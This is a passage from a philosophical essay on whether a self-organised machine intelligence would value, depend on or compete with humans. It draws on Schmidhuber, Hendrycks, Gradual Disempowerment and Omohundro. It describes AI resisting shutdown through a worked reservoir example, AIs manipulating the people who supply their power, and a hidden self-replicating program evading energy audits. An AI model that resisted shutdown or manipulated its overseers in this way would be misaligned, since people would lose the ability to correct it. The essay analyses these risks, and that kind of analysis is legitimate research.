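### Whether people are too complex to exhaust

The best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a human society may contain more than any observer could fully learn or simulate. Musk nearly made this argument when he told Patel that an AI without humans could no longer see how humanity might evolve.

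An advanced AI is unlikely to lack the computing power for a simulation, though it would need to know what to compute. Schmidhuber estimated in his essay that all human brains together perform at most 10³⁰ meaningful operations per second, and that the laws of physics would allow one kilogram of computing material to perform more than 10²⁰ times as many.

A more serious obstacle is that the AI would have to know the exact state of the society it wanted to simulate. If small errors doubled every day, predicting ten days further ahead would take measurements about 1,000 times as precise. The simulation would soon show a history that could have happened instead of the one that was going to happen. That would be enough for an AI that wanted to know how societies work in general, but one that wanted to know what these particular people would do next would have to leave them alive and watch them.

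However, Schmidhuber's agent values new patterns it can learn, not unpredictability itself. If the part of human history that no simulation can reproduce is just a series of accidents, it would interest a curious AI no more than white noise. To hold its interest, humans would have to keep producing new patterns that it could learn.

Humans do seem to produce new patterns. People invent games, musical styles, slang and laws with rules that did not exist a century earlier. In the small example, the tenant might take a night job, which would give the agent a new routine to discover. If humanity produced new patterns worth g bits a year and the AI could learn faster than that, it would eventually learn all the existing patterns. Its reward from watching humans would then fall to at most g bits a year, but need not reach zero.

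This fits a more recent definition of interestingness. In *Position*, a 2026 conference presentation, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define it as the compression progress an agent can expect from continuing to engage with something. An AI that had learned most of what there was to know about humans could therefore still find them interesting if it expected them to come up with something new.

Whether it would keep them for that reason depends on what else it could do with the Earth. Watching people takes little effort, and an AI could do it while studying its puzzle devices and other machines. But to leave people free, it would have to leave them their land and sunlight. If those resources could produce more than g bits a year in some other way, a purely curious AI would use the resources that way instead.

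An AI that kept people around to see what they would do next would have good reason not to interfere. A primatologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees settle a feud has to let them fight. The AI might likewise let a war or famine run its course, since stopping it would spoil the observation.

### Ants and what they would want

Schmidhuber meant his comparison with ants to be reassuring. He told BCG that people do not set out to kill ants for being less intelligent, and that there are still many more ants than humans. But a builder who has no interest in ants will pour a foundation over their nest without checking. Human interest does not always benefit ants either. Some researchers fill a nest with molten aluminium to see its shape, which kills the colony.

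In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what it would mean for humans who cared about ants to do what ants want, judged by the ants' own concepts. He answers with a series of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants in different ways.

In one memoir, the humans get such deep satisfaction from killing anteaters to protect a colony that they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them next to the ants to spear them. In another, the humans have identified a fungus that is destroying the colonies, but they may only do things an ant could recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the others and cannot develop an antifungal. In a third, they fill other planets with laboratories for ant safety, while the ants stay on Earth in hills that nobody may alter because the Ant Hill is sacred.

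The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, it has concluded that the ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, and engineers are building the spaceships.

Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. The members of his council have studied ants carefully, but this has not helped them, because an ant that could form an opinion about space travel would have to be a very different creature. In their narrow-target argument, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that there is a right way to care about humans, which an AI would probably miss. Conitzer's memoirs raise the possibility that there is no right way for a sufficiently superior mind to care about them.

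The comparison with ants may exaggerate the problem. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI might become more intelligent than humans without leaving them as far behind as humans have left ants. People could then still understand the important choices with effort and help. Unlike ants, they can also say what they want and refuse what they don't. Conitzer's standard is also high, since someone who steps around an anthill helps the ants without any theory of their preferences. People could live quite well beside a machine that showed them the same modest consideration.

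But curiosity would not give the machine a reason to avoid harming people. Schmidhuber's formula does not include the welfare of the people being observed. If an AI could learn 900 bits from a town in a good year and 901 from the same town in a famine, and nothing else mattered to it, it would prefer the famine. Curiosity would make it pay attention to people, and would give it a reason to want them to exist for as long as they kept surprising it, but any concern for their welfare would have to come from something else.

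## The view that it would need humans or compete with them

A machine intelligence that was neither kind nor curious could still depend on people. Computers run on electricity that people generate and on chips that people make, and people mostly decide which programs to copy and which machines to leave running. If programs compete to persist, those that respond well to what people do should last longer. This could give a machine intelligence a stake in humans without anyone designing it to have one.

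Some writers who accept this expect machines and people to become partners, while others expect them to become rivals.

### How selection produces a response to humans

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals have to differ, later ones have to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds have to spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which people abandoned after it became slow and stopped working properly with many websites. Microsoft now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even though browsers don't reproduce.

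The Price equation describes how selection changes the average of a trait. Let z be 1 for a program that responds to humans and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be the number of copies a program leaves. If every copy has the same z as its original, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where a bar marks an average over all the programs, Δz̄ is the change in the average of z in one generation, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. To find the covariance, multiply each program's w by its z, average the results, and subtract the product of the two separate averages.

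Suppose half the programs respond to humans and leave 1.2 copies each on average, while the rest leave 1.0. The average of w is then 1.1. The average of the product wz is 0.6, and the product of the separate averages is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the covariance is 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045, so the share of responsive programs rises from 50% to 54.5%. Counting copies gives the same answer, since out of 100 programs the 50 responsive ones leave 60 copies and the others leave 50, and 60 out of 110 is 54.5%. If these copying rates held, more than 99% of the programs would respond to humans after 26 generations.

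The equation doesn't explain why the responsive programs leave more copies, since a helpful program and a parasitic one can have exactly the same covariance. People might copy the programs because they are useful, or only because they seem useful. Hendrycks thinks both traits could spread, and so could being hard to switch off, which a program might achieve by getting its operators to rely on it for their basic needs.

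### Intelligence through symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research team at Google, expects a partnership between humans and machine intelligence. According to a lecture announcement, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), he thinks life grows more complex mainly through symbiogenesis, in which small replicating entities merge into larger ones. He draws on experiments with self-copying programs. He also believes similar partnerships caused intelligence to grow rapidly among the ancestors of humans and other big-brained animals.

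*What Is Intelligence?*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the 2025 book of the same name, explains that computational entities in a symbiotic relationship have to model each other. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, each have to predict when the other will stop, turn or lift. A machine intelligence that developed alongside people would likewise have to pay attention to them, because its success would depend on what they did next.

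In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation between Agüera y Arcas and the theorist Benjamin Bratton, Bratton says that each major transition in the history of life keeps what came before it. If the next one did too, people would survive inside whatever followed them. Reboil's *What is Intelligence? (Long Now Talk)* (2025), a wiki page about another talk by Agüera y Arcas, reports that he expects human thought to take on a new role. He compares this with the microbes that became mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy.

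This history is less reassuring than it looks, because anyone who searches living cells for former partners will find only the ones the cells kept. Cells could have taken in many others, used them for a while and lost them, and we would not find those today.

### People as parts of a global brain

Heylighen treats people as parts of the intelligence. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* describes a network of the planet's people and their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. The network solves problems and discovers new ideas, but no person, organisation or machine controls it.

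Heylighen (2007) suggests in *The Global Superorganism* that society regulates itself through the market, much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. If frost destroys part of the coffee harvest, the price rises, some people switch to tea, and growers elsewhere plant more coffee. Supply then recovers without anyone managing it.

A global brain of this kind would depend on people and constantly use information about them, but it might not have any preferences. The market restores the coffee supply without having a preference about coffee, just as a thermostat regulates temperature without having a preference about warmth. A network that solved much harder problems could also lack preferences.

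### One evolutionary individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider an even closer union in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). Several times in the history of life, things that once reproduced separately have become parts of a larger unit that selection acts on as a whole. Single cells formed animals, and solitary insects formed colonies. Rainey and Hochberg find the complex cell especially instructive because it arose when two unrelated microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined.

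Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system that humans first design, but which then spreads through institutions because it persists and coordinates people well. It learns from humanity, begins to shape it, and modifies its own code. In the extreme case, they suggest, AI would become an information centre that coordinates human memory and decisions, while people would supply reproduction, energy and bodies.

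Selection could act on people and AI together only if a combination of the two produced similar combinations. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that this could be quite easy. Children already resemble their parents, so copying the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to their children's would be enough. A family whose AI helped it do well would then pass on both its genes and its AI.

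*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a version of this view that involves businesses. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. If an AI contained a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, somebody could copy it to another place, where it would recruit staff and run a similar company. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that reproduced most reliably. These businesses would probably select and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. Nobody would have to intend this outcome, which makes it a plausible way for a self-organised system to come to include humans as parts.

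Such a system might evolve as a unit without being a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts Rainey and Hochberg's framework and asks what else a combination of humans and AI would need in order to be a cognitive individual. Lichens, for example, are partnerships between a fungus and algae or bacteria. Some reproduce as a unit, by shedding fragments that contain both partners and grow into new lichens, but no part of a lichen thinks.

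### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Companies and armed forces would adopt the most effective agents, because any organisation that held back would lose to its rivals. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better. Over time, people would check the successful agents less and give them broader tasks.

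He goes through the usual explanations for cooperation in nature, including kinship and returning favours, and doubts that any of them would protect people. Humans cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and he thinks a far more capable AI would likewise have little to gain from helping humans.

A gene for helping relatives can spread if

rb > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely they are related. For full sisters r is usually one half, so helping a sister can be favourable if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI and a human, r is close to zero. Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us the way we treat cows.

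Groups that cooperate can also outcompete groups that don't. But for this to help people, groups of humans and AIs would have to do better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks doubts they would once AIs were better at everything, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its verdicts. He adds that chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and attack other troops viciously.

These arguments are weaker while AIs still need people. A group of AIs that relied on people for electricity would be poorly placed to compete with them, however intelligent the AIs were. If several AI systems competed with one another, each might try to win the support of the people who ran the power stations. This would give people bargaining power, but it would also give the AIs a reason to manipulate them.

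But depending on someone does not guarantee treating them well. Rainey describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that escaped the animal in which they began and now spread between animals, evolving as they go. The tumours cannot live without their hosts, but the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils usually kill the devils. A tumour lineage can still survive if it spreads to a new devil before the old one dies.

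Schmidhuber doubts that anyone could prevent competition among AIs with different goals. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that once somebody publishes a recipe for powerful self-improving AIs, many users will give them goals that conflict with human ones. He expects physics and the available resources to then determine which AIs multiply. Asked in effect which values are good, he answers, "The survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values."

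This does not tell us which values would survive. If AIs that cooperated with people outcompeted the others, the survivors might well value cooperation. They might also disapprove of how they came to survive, just as many people today live on land that their ancestors took by force and think the conquest was wrong.

### When the dependence ends

The main objection to relying on a machine's stake in humans is that the stake lasts only as long as the dependence. Suppose machines take over the power stations and chip factories, so that people no longer affect which programs persist. Responding to humans still uses time and memory, and programs that do it now leave 2% fewer copies than the others. If the population starts with equal numbers of both kinds, the ratio of responsive programs to the rest after t generations is 0.98ᵗ. A share of 1% corresponds to a ratio of 1 to 99, so the time it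 takes to fall that far is

t = ln 99 / −ln 0.98 ≈ 227 generations.

If the responsive programs had first risen to 99%, they would take another 227 generations to fall back to 50%. The decline is about nine times slower than the rise in the earlier example because ignoring humans gives only a small advantage. At one generation a year, it would take more than two centuries. But Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and at 1,000 generations an hour it would take about 14 minutes.

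People could counteract the decline if they still had access to the programs. Suppose responding to humans reduces a program's copying by a fraction s, and after each generation someone repairs a fraction m of the programs that don't respond to humans. If m is smaller than s, the share of responsive programs settles at m/s. If s is 2%, repairing 1% of the unresponsive programs each generation would keep half of all programs responsive, and repairing 2% would eventually make all of them responsive. But people who no longer ran the machines might not be able to repair the programs.

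Machine intelligence could also come to need far fewer people long before it stopped needing any. If a network needed 10,000 technicians, it would have a strong reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers, doctors and others who supported them, but not the same reason to look after eight billion people.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to the economy, the state and culture. Nobody designed any of these as a whole, so they are useful precedents for a self-organised intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues think all three serve people fairly well, partly because they have always needed people to run them. They argue that AI could remove this need step by step, without a sudden takeover.

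Someone who wants a cup of coffee can usually buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas have their own reasons to provide it. The customer has money mainly because other people need the customer's work. For over a century, about 60% of American national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AIs did the work instead, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

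States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this gave governments a reason to educate people and extend their political rights. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to do either. Gulf monarchies that depend largely on oil revenue provide a partial test. They give their citizens little say in government, which fits the argument, but many of these states also provide free schools and hospitals. However, their rulers are humans who live among their subjects and still need soldiers and police.

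Cultural beliefs and customs have always needed human minds to carry them, so a custom that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to die out. AIs could keep such a custom going without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which became part of later models' training data. A short prompt can now bring out a similar personality in models from other companies.

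In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could become richer while losing influence. Suppose people begin with 90% of all income and AI systems with 10%, and human income then grows by 2% a year while AI income grows by 10%. After 50 years, people would earn 2.7 times as much, but their share of all income would be only about 17%. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, until some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is producing more than ever.

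### Replies to gradual disempowerment

A commenter in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since people who own the companies that use AI should receive the profits even when nobody needs their labour. The commenter also asked why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy served machines.

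Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income might keep people prosperous, at least in the milder case. But they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which could make these protections much harder to win. The protections also depend on courts still enforcing property rights and governments still counting votes. If machines gradually took over the courts and ministries too, people would have to hope that the machines kept following the old rules.

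*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies instead that this kind of outcome is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and that people might be able to deal with the problems as they appear. It also argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that reliably did what was good for them could be an improvement. This may be right for AI that somebody has successfully designed to serve people, but it gives little reassurance about an intelligence that organised itself, because nobody would have designed it to serve them.

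Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also depends on machines becoming good at nearly everything people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped while machines still needed people to build factories or repair cables, those people would keep their bargaining power, and the stake would last.

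### What a whole owes its parts

In a fractal organisation that included humans, a person might be to the intelligence roughly what a cell is to a body. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* raises the question of how anyone could assess guesses about a higher-level organism that does not exist yet or is only beginning to emerge. People can at least examine bodies as an example.

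A whole can depend completely on one kind of part and still be indifferent to each individual part. People need red blood cells to live, for example, but don't depend on any particular one. An adult has about 25 trillion of them, and each lasts about 120 days, so the body loses and replaces some 200 billion a day. The spleen and liver break down the old cells, and the body reuses their iron.

The body protects its neurons more than most other cells. It replaces few, if any, of those in the outer layer of the brain. The skull shields them, and a barrier keeps many harmful substances in the blood away from them. During starvation, the brain shrinks much less than other organs. A network that depended on people might likewise protect someone whose knowledge it could not replace, at least until it had trained a substitute.

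Rainey's comparison with mitochondria suggests that even an essential part can lose its independence. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which controls much of what the cell does, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become essential but subordinate. Having created AI would give them no claim to control the combination, because selection would favour whichever part best coordinated the whole.

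Mitochondria have at least survived in this role for more than a billion years. But cells get rid of mitochondria they have no use for. A maturing red blood cell destroys its own. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism isolated from a chinchilla's gut, has none. Its ancestors had mitochondria, and apparently lost them after acquiring bacterial genes that could do the one essential job the mitochondria still had.

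In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), Hochberg says that a union of humans and AI would not necessarily be threatening, because in many earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy but the result was a more complex and stable form of organisation. This is true of the resulting organisms, but it does not mean that every part was better off.

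Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* is more optimistic and claims that closer integration will increase individual freedom and diversity. Heylighen also points out that organisms are less centralised than people once thought, and their collective intelligence comes from free interactions among autonomous components. But Rainey finds that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition to a new kind of individual.

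The parts of a system can become more diverse without becoming freer. A human body contains hundreds of types of cell, far more than its single-celled ancestors did, but a liver cell cannot move to the lungs or leave to live by itself. People in large societies have so far kept more freedom than cells. Someone in a city can usually choose among more occupations than someone in a small village, and can leave a job they dislike. Employers have a reason to treat workers decently because replacing them takes time and money, but this reason would disappear if a machine could take over their work immediately.

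People also differ from cells in that they can care about one another. Many nurses care about their patients, and this affects what a hospital does, even though the hospital itself has no feelings. An intelligence with people among its parts could likewise treat humans well without any concern of its own, as long as those people still made some of the decisions.

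## The view that nothing has interests unless it can perish

Some philosophers and biologists hold that events can be good or bad only for a system that has to keep acting in order to exist. They think computers don't meet this condition, however intelligent they become, and so want nothing. Such a machine would be indifferent to humans only in the sense that a hurricane is indifferent to the people in a town it destroys. A negligent landlord, by contrast, does want things, but his tenants' welfare is not among them.

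The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden said in a lecture that robots will not take over because they don't care. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a blog post about the lecture, agrees that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but finds that Boden did not convincingly explain why computers could never have it. The fullest attempt to explain why starts from the fact that living things have to eat.

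### From need to interest

In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics explained purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, detects a ship, steers towards it, and corrects its course when the ship turns. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) recounts the reply of the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas thought that purpose required more than perceiving and moving. Something between the two had to have a reason to want the ship hit, and he thought the torpedo contained nothing of the kind. He wrote that for an organism "to be going is its very existence", whereas a torpedo is the same torpedo whether it is running or lying on a rack.

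Jonas traced this difference to metabolism. Most of the water in a person's body leaves within a month, and the person survives only by taking in more. An organism can therefore outlast any particular matter it contains, but it dies if the supply of new matter stops. Jonas concluded that an organism has, at minimum, a concern to continue existing. This is a concern for itself and does not imply concern for anyone else.

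Frozen embryos are an awkward case for Jonas. Children have been born from embryos that spent about 30 years in liquid nitrogen, where metabolism stops. He could answer that an embryo has no needs while frozen and acquires them when it thaws. But by the same reasoning, a machine with an off switch could still have interests while it runs. The test would be whether the running machine has to do anything to keep itself in existence.

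### Producing oneself and regulating oneself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of existence without referring to feelings or purposes. In the 1970s they introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct unit. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself.

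Andreas Weber and Varela later argued that self-production gives a system a purpose of its own. They drew on Immanuel Kant, who had observed that the parts of an organism exist for one another and also produce one another. The parts of a watch work together but don't produce one another, so the watch's purpose comes from the watchmaker, whereas a cell's purpose comes from the cell itself.

This leaves a gap, because a system either produces itself or it doesn't, so autopoiesis supplies only one standard, that the process must not stop. By that standard, hunger, injury and fatigue would not be bad for a cell until one of them killed it, when the cell would no longer exist to be harmed. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, proposed that a system also needs adaptivity. It has to detect whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them before it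 reaches them.

Suppose a cell holds x units of sugar, burns u units a minute and takes in i units a minute. If u is greater than i, its remaining time is

T = x / (u − i).

A cell that has 100 units of energy, burns three a minute and takes in one will run out in 50 minutes. Without adaptivity, it behaves the same in the last minute as in the first. An adaptive cell might start swimming when its store falls to 40 units, after half an hour, and keep going until it takes in more than it burns. For the adaptive cell, running low is already bad while it can still do something about it.

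Di Paolo's condition is needed to exclude hurricanes, which can also perish. A hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater and dies within days over land. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that outside forces drive rivers, hurricanes and flames, whereas evolution has given organisms an internal drive to maintain and repair themselves. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, instead treats fire as an elementary form of life because, once lit, it draws in its own air and grows by itself. Neither a hurricane nor a fire meets Di Paolo's condition; a fire, for example, burns no differently because its wood is about to run out.

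Even if a system is adaptive, needing something may not amount to having an interest in it. *Living systems*, a critique from within this tradition, accepts the biology but argues that the way organisms interact with their surroundings does not justify talk of purposes. Froese and Ziemke themselves concede that the conclusion does not follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it gives. Their view is a proposal about what purposes are, and organisms are its only clear examples.

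### Why ordinary machines fail the test

Engineers sometimes give a robot two extra inputs and label them hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke argue that these labels mean something only to the engineers. Their example is a hypothetical robot that moves around a table without stopping or falling off. If an experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on the left half, crossing the middle would be a failure only in the experimenter's opinion, because it makes no difference to the robot.

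They propose that a machine with goals of its own would have to generate its own identity, as a cell does, and regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive. They call the first condition the hard problem. Engineers cannot solve it by assembling a machine from parts, because the engineers would then have generated its identity. Artificial evolution doesn't solve it either, because the programmer specifies in advance what counts as an individual. Engineers could only design an environment in which such a system might form by itself.

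This resembles Scharf's suggestion of creating the conditions for intelligence and letting it emerge. If Froese and Ziemke are right, only a self-organised machine could have interests of its own, contrary to the expectation that a mind without a designer would lack interests because nobody gave it any.

Harvey (2024) reached a similar verdict on existing AI in a survey in *Artificial Life*. He divides a century of research into a computational tradition and a cybernetic one inspired by living things. The cybernetic tradition supplied the techniques behind deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. But researchers kept framing their problems in the computational way, as building tools for people to use, and tools have no motivations. Harvey concludes that any danger can be blamed entirely on the human users, since "the robots could not care less". His claim is about what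 people have chosen to build, so it leaves open what a machine that nobody built as a tool would be like.

### Whether chemistry is required

If having interests requires metabolism, no computer program can have them. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) reports that the strictest writers tie autonomy to biological self-production, while others accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. Varela himself thought autonomy could exist without chemistry, and applied the idea to immune systems, nervous systems and societies. He required a set of processes that depend on one another to keep going and that together form a recognisable unit.

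*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a proposal to base an artificial agent's values on self-sustaining patterns of perception and action, such as habits. A smoker's habit lasts only as long as the smoker keeps smoking, and each cigarette makes the next more likely. The habit has its own conditions for survival, which can conflict with the body's. A machine might likewise develop routines that sustain themselves, and so have something to lose even without a metabolism.

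Kiefer gives a reason to doubt that ordinary software could ever have interests. He argues that thinking and bodily processes are inseparable in a living thing, so what the organism knows dies with its body. A digital program can move to another computer and carry on, so in his view it lacks true motivation. He takes this as evidence against the fear that AI systems will spontaneously evolve into successful schemers.

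Copying makes software hard to destroy. If a program has ten copies and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing them all that year is one in ten billion. But the losses are not independent if all the copies rely on the same electricity grid or company. Programs that compete for limited memory can also overwrite one another faster than anyone backs them up. Whether software can perish depends on where it is stored, so Kiefer's argument is stronger for a commercial model in secure storage than for a program competing for memory.

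Froese and Ziemke add that researchers still disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be one. Skeptics can point out that a simulated cell makes no actual membrane, but others can reply that a program really does vanish when another overwrites it. An argument from need cannot settle this, because that argument itself depends on whether keeping a pattern in memory counts as staying in existence.

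### Giving a machine something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want to build machines that can be harmed. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their proposal. It starts from homeostasis, the way living things keep temperature, chemical balances and other conditions within a narrow range. A metal robot with a steady power supply has little to monitor. Man and Damasio would make the body from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in its skin could threaten what lay underneath. The robot would have to relate outside events to its own condition, and they think the signals that did this would be equivalent to feelings. Its basic goals and values would then be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

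In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested part of the idea on a neural network that classified handwritten digits. Some digits raised the network's learning rate and others lowered it, so its inputs affected how well it could keep learning. The experimenters also changed which label belonged to which digit over time. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

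The experiment shows that vulnerability can help a system learn, so selection might favour it. But the experiment doesn't show that anything mattered to the network. The experimenters decided what each digit would do, just as somebody decided which half of the table the robot should stay on. And a network with a low learning rate still exists.

A robot that guarded its own existence might also be dangerous to people. Man and Damasio think it would not be if it also had empathy, by which they mean an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others. Their two rules for robots are to feel good and to feel empathy. In a self-organised machine, need might produce something like the first rule, but no designer would install the second. The machine would have a reason to regulate its own temperature, for example, but so far no reason to care about the welfare of others.

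### Danger below human intelligence

Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* (*Organisms*, 2025) accepts the link between life and agency and finds it alarming. He defines a biological agent as a system that captures energy, uses it to maintain itself and can reproduce. Evolution produced such agents long before it produced intelligence. Hossaini remarks that bacteria, which have no brains, kill more people than smart bombs do. A machine that sought energy and made its own replacements could be far less intelligent than a human and still spread like zebra mussels, a shellfish that has invaded many lakes and rivers.

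He suggests that such agents might already exist on the internet and that nobody has looked. He proposes restricting machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, preparing for outbreaks as health agencies prepare for epidemics, and checking digital systems for unexplained patterns of energy use.

An audit would have to be fine-grained. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts can run about 200,000 servers at 500 watts each, so a program that had taken over one server would account for 0.0005% of the electricity. If the program doubled every day and the auditors noticed only when 1% of the power was unaccounted for, they would find it after 11 days, less than a week before it took over every server. A program hidden inside work that people had requested might not raise the total at all.

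Software also captures energy only indirectly, since the power company delivers electricity to the server whatever the program does. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) records a similar objection to calling language models alive, which is that they depend on machines and code they do not make. But no organism makes everything it needs. Humans cannot produce vitamin C or the oxygen they breathe, and a tapeworm has no gut because its host digests its food. A program that got people to keep running it would be living off them in much the same way. The objection gives more reason to think that today's models do little for their own upkeep than that no program could do more.

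If interests did arise from need, the earliest would concern energy and repair. Hard disks fail at a rate of roughly 1.5% a year, so a system spread over 100,000 of them would lose about four a day. It would also need electricity and cooling. People currently supply all of this, and a system that regulated itself in Di Paolo's sense would have to respond to signs that the supply was about to fail, including changes in people's behaviour. It would therefore have a stake in humans before almost anything else, but like a thirsty animal's stake in a water hole, this would involve no concern for their welfare.

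### Survival as a means

The strongest objection is that a system can fight for its existence without needing anything in Jonas's sense. The biologist and novelist Peter Watts doubted this in *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering* (2012). He wrote that human fears and desires come from brain structures that evolved over millions of years, and that an AI without them would not fear for its life. He thought intelligence, or even self-awareness, need not come with an agenda.

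A reader, Alexander Kruel, answered him with the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The abstract describes tendencies that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless explicitly counteracted. They include protecting oneself from harm, and largely match the instrumental goals that Bostrom later described. Omohundro called them drives, but an AI could have them without having feelings.

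The reasoning needs only a goal and a forecast. Suppose a program has to keep a reservoir within safe limits for a year. It estimates a 95% chance of success if it keeps running and 60% if somebody switches it off. Making itself hard to switch off would use effort that lowers its chance to 90%. It should do so, because 90% is still better than 60%. In general it resists whenever

P(success | running) − k > P(success | off),

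where k is what the resistance costs in lost chances of success. Nothing in the formula refers to hunger or fear.

Heylighen rejects this as well. He argues that language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no drive of their own to preserve themselves. He also thinks no machine could be the perfect maximiser described in such arguments, because real decisions involve too many considerations to calculate. His example of an ordinary purchase has 24 criteria, and with only ten possible scores on each, there would be 10²⁴ combinations. Living things cope because they use their values to judge what is relevant, and he thinks an intelligence cut off from such values would be unable to cope.

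He is probably right that nothing can compute a complete ranking of all outcomes, but the reservoir program needs only the rough judgement that a program that is off cannot open a valve. It also matters little that someone else gave it the goal, since a hired guard can defend a building as fiercely as its owner. Omohundro's argument therefore refutes the claim that only a perishable thing will act to survive.

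Omohundro's argument starts with systems that already seek goals, so it does not explain where a goal would come from without a designer. The known source of undesigned goals is the history of living things, in which need and selection worked together. Among programs, selection might be enough without need, since the programs that happen to persist are the ones that remain. If neither operated, survival would not be a means to anything, and the comparison with the hurricane would hold.

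### If behaviour decides

Someone could define interests by behaviour rather than metabolism. One test is to put obstacles in a system's way and see whether it reaches the same result by another route. The reservoir program would pass if it opened a second valve when the first one jammed. By this standard, a machine could take all three kinds of interest in humans, even concern.

The argument from need would still predict a difference in behaviour. If a better program had a 99% chance of keeping the reservoir safe, the old one would have a reason to let itself be switched off, whereas an animal does not let itself die because a fitter one could take its place. A machine that survives only as a means to complete a task should also have no reason to keep going once the task is finished, although some tasks have no clear end, as with Bostrom's paperclip-counter, which never stops checking its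 total. A machine that went on protecting itself after its goals were met or handed over would behave more like an organism than like Omohundro's planner.

No such test would reveal what Kiefer cares about, which is whether a machine has any real capacity to value things. He thinks it would be a disaster for life if machines without that capacity replaced living beings, because nothing would matter to the machines. This is a reason to want to know whether a machine has interests in his sense, but it doesn't protect anyone in the machine's way.

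*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, proposes judging whether a system cares by how its goals are distributed among its parts, rather than by its metabolism or outward behaviour alone. Somebody could satisfy a corporation's single aim of profit by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to deceive a volunteer club they would have to deceive each member about the thing that member wanted. A fractal organisation could be like the club, with goals at every level. If many of its parts independently tracked how people were doing, a false report that everyone was well would not easily satisfy the whole.

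## What the origin of life can and cannot show

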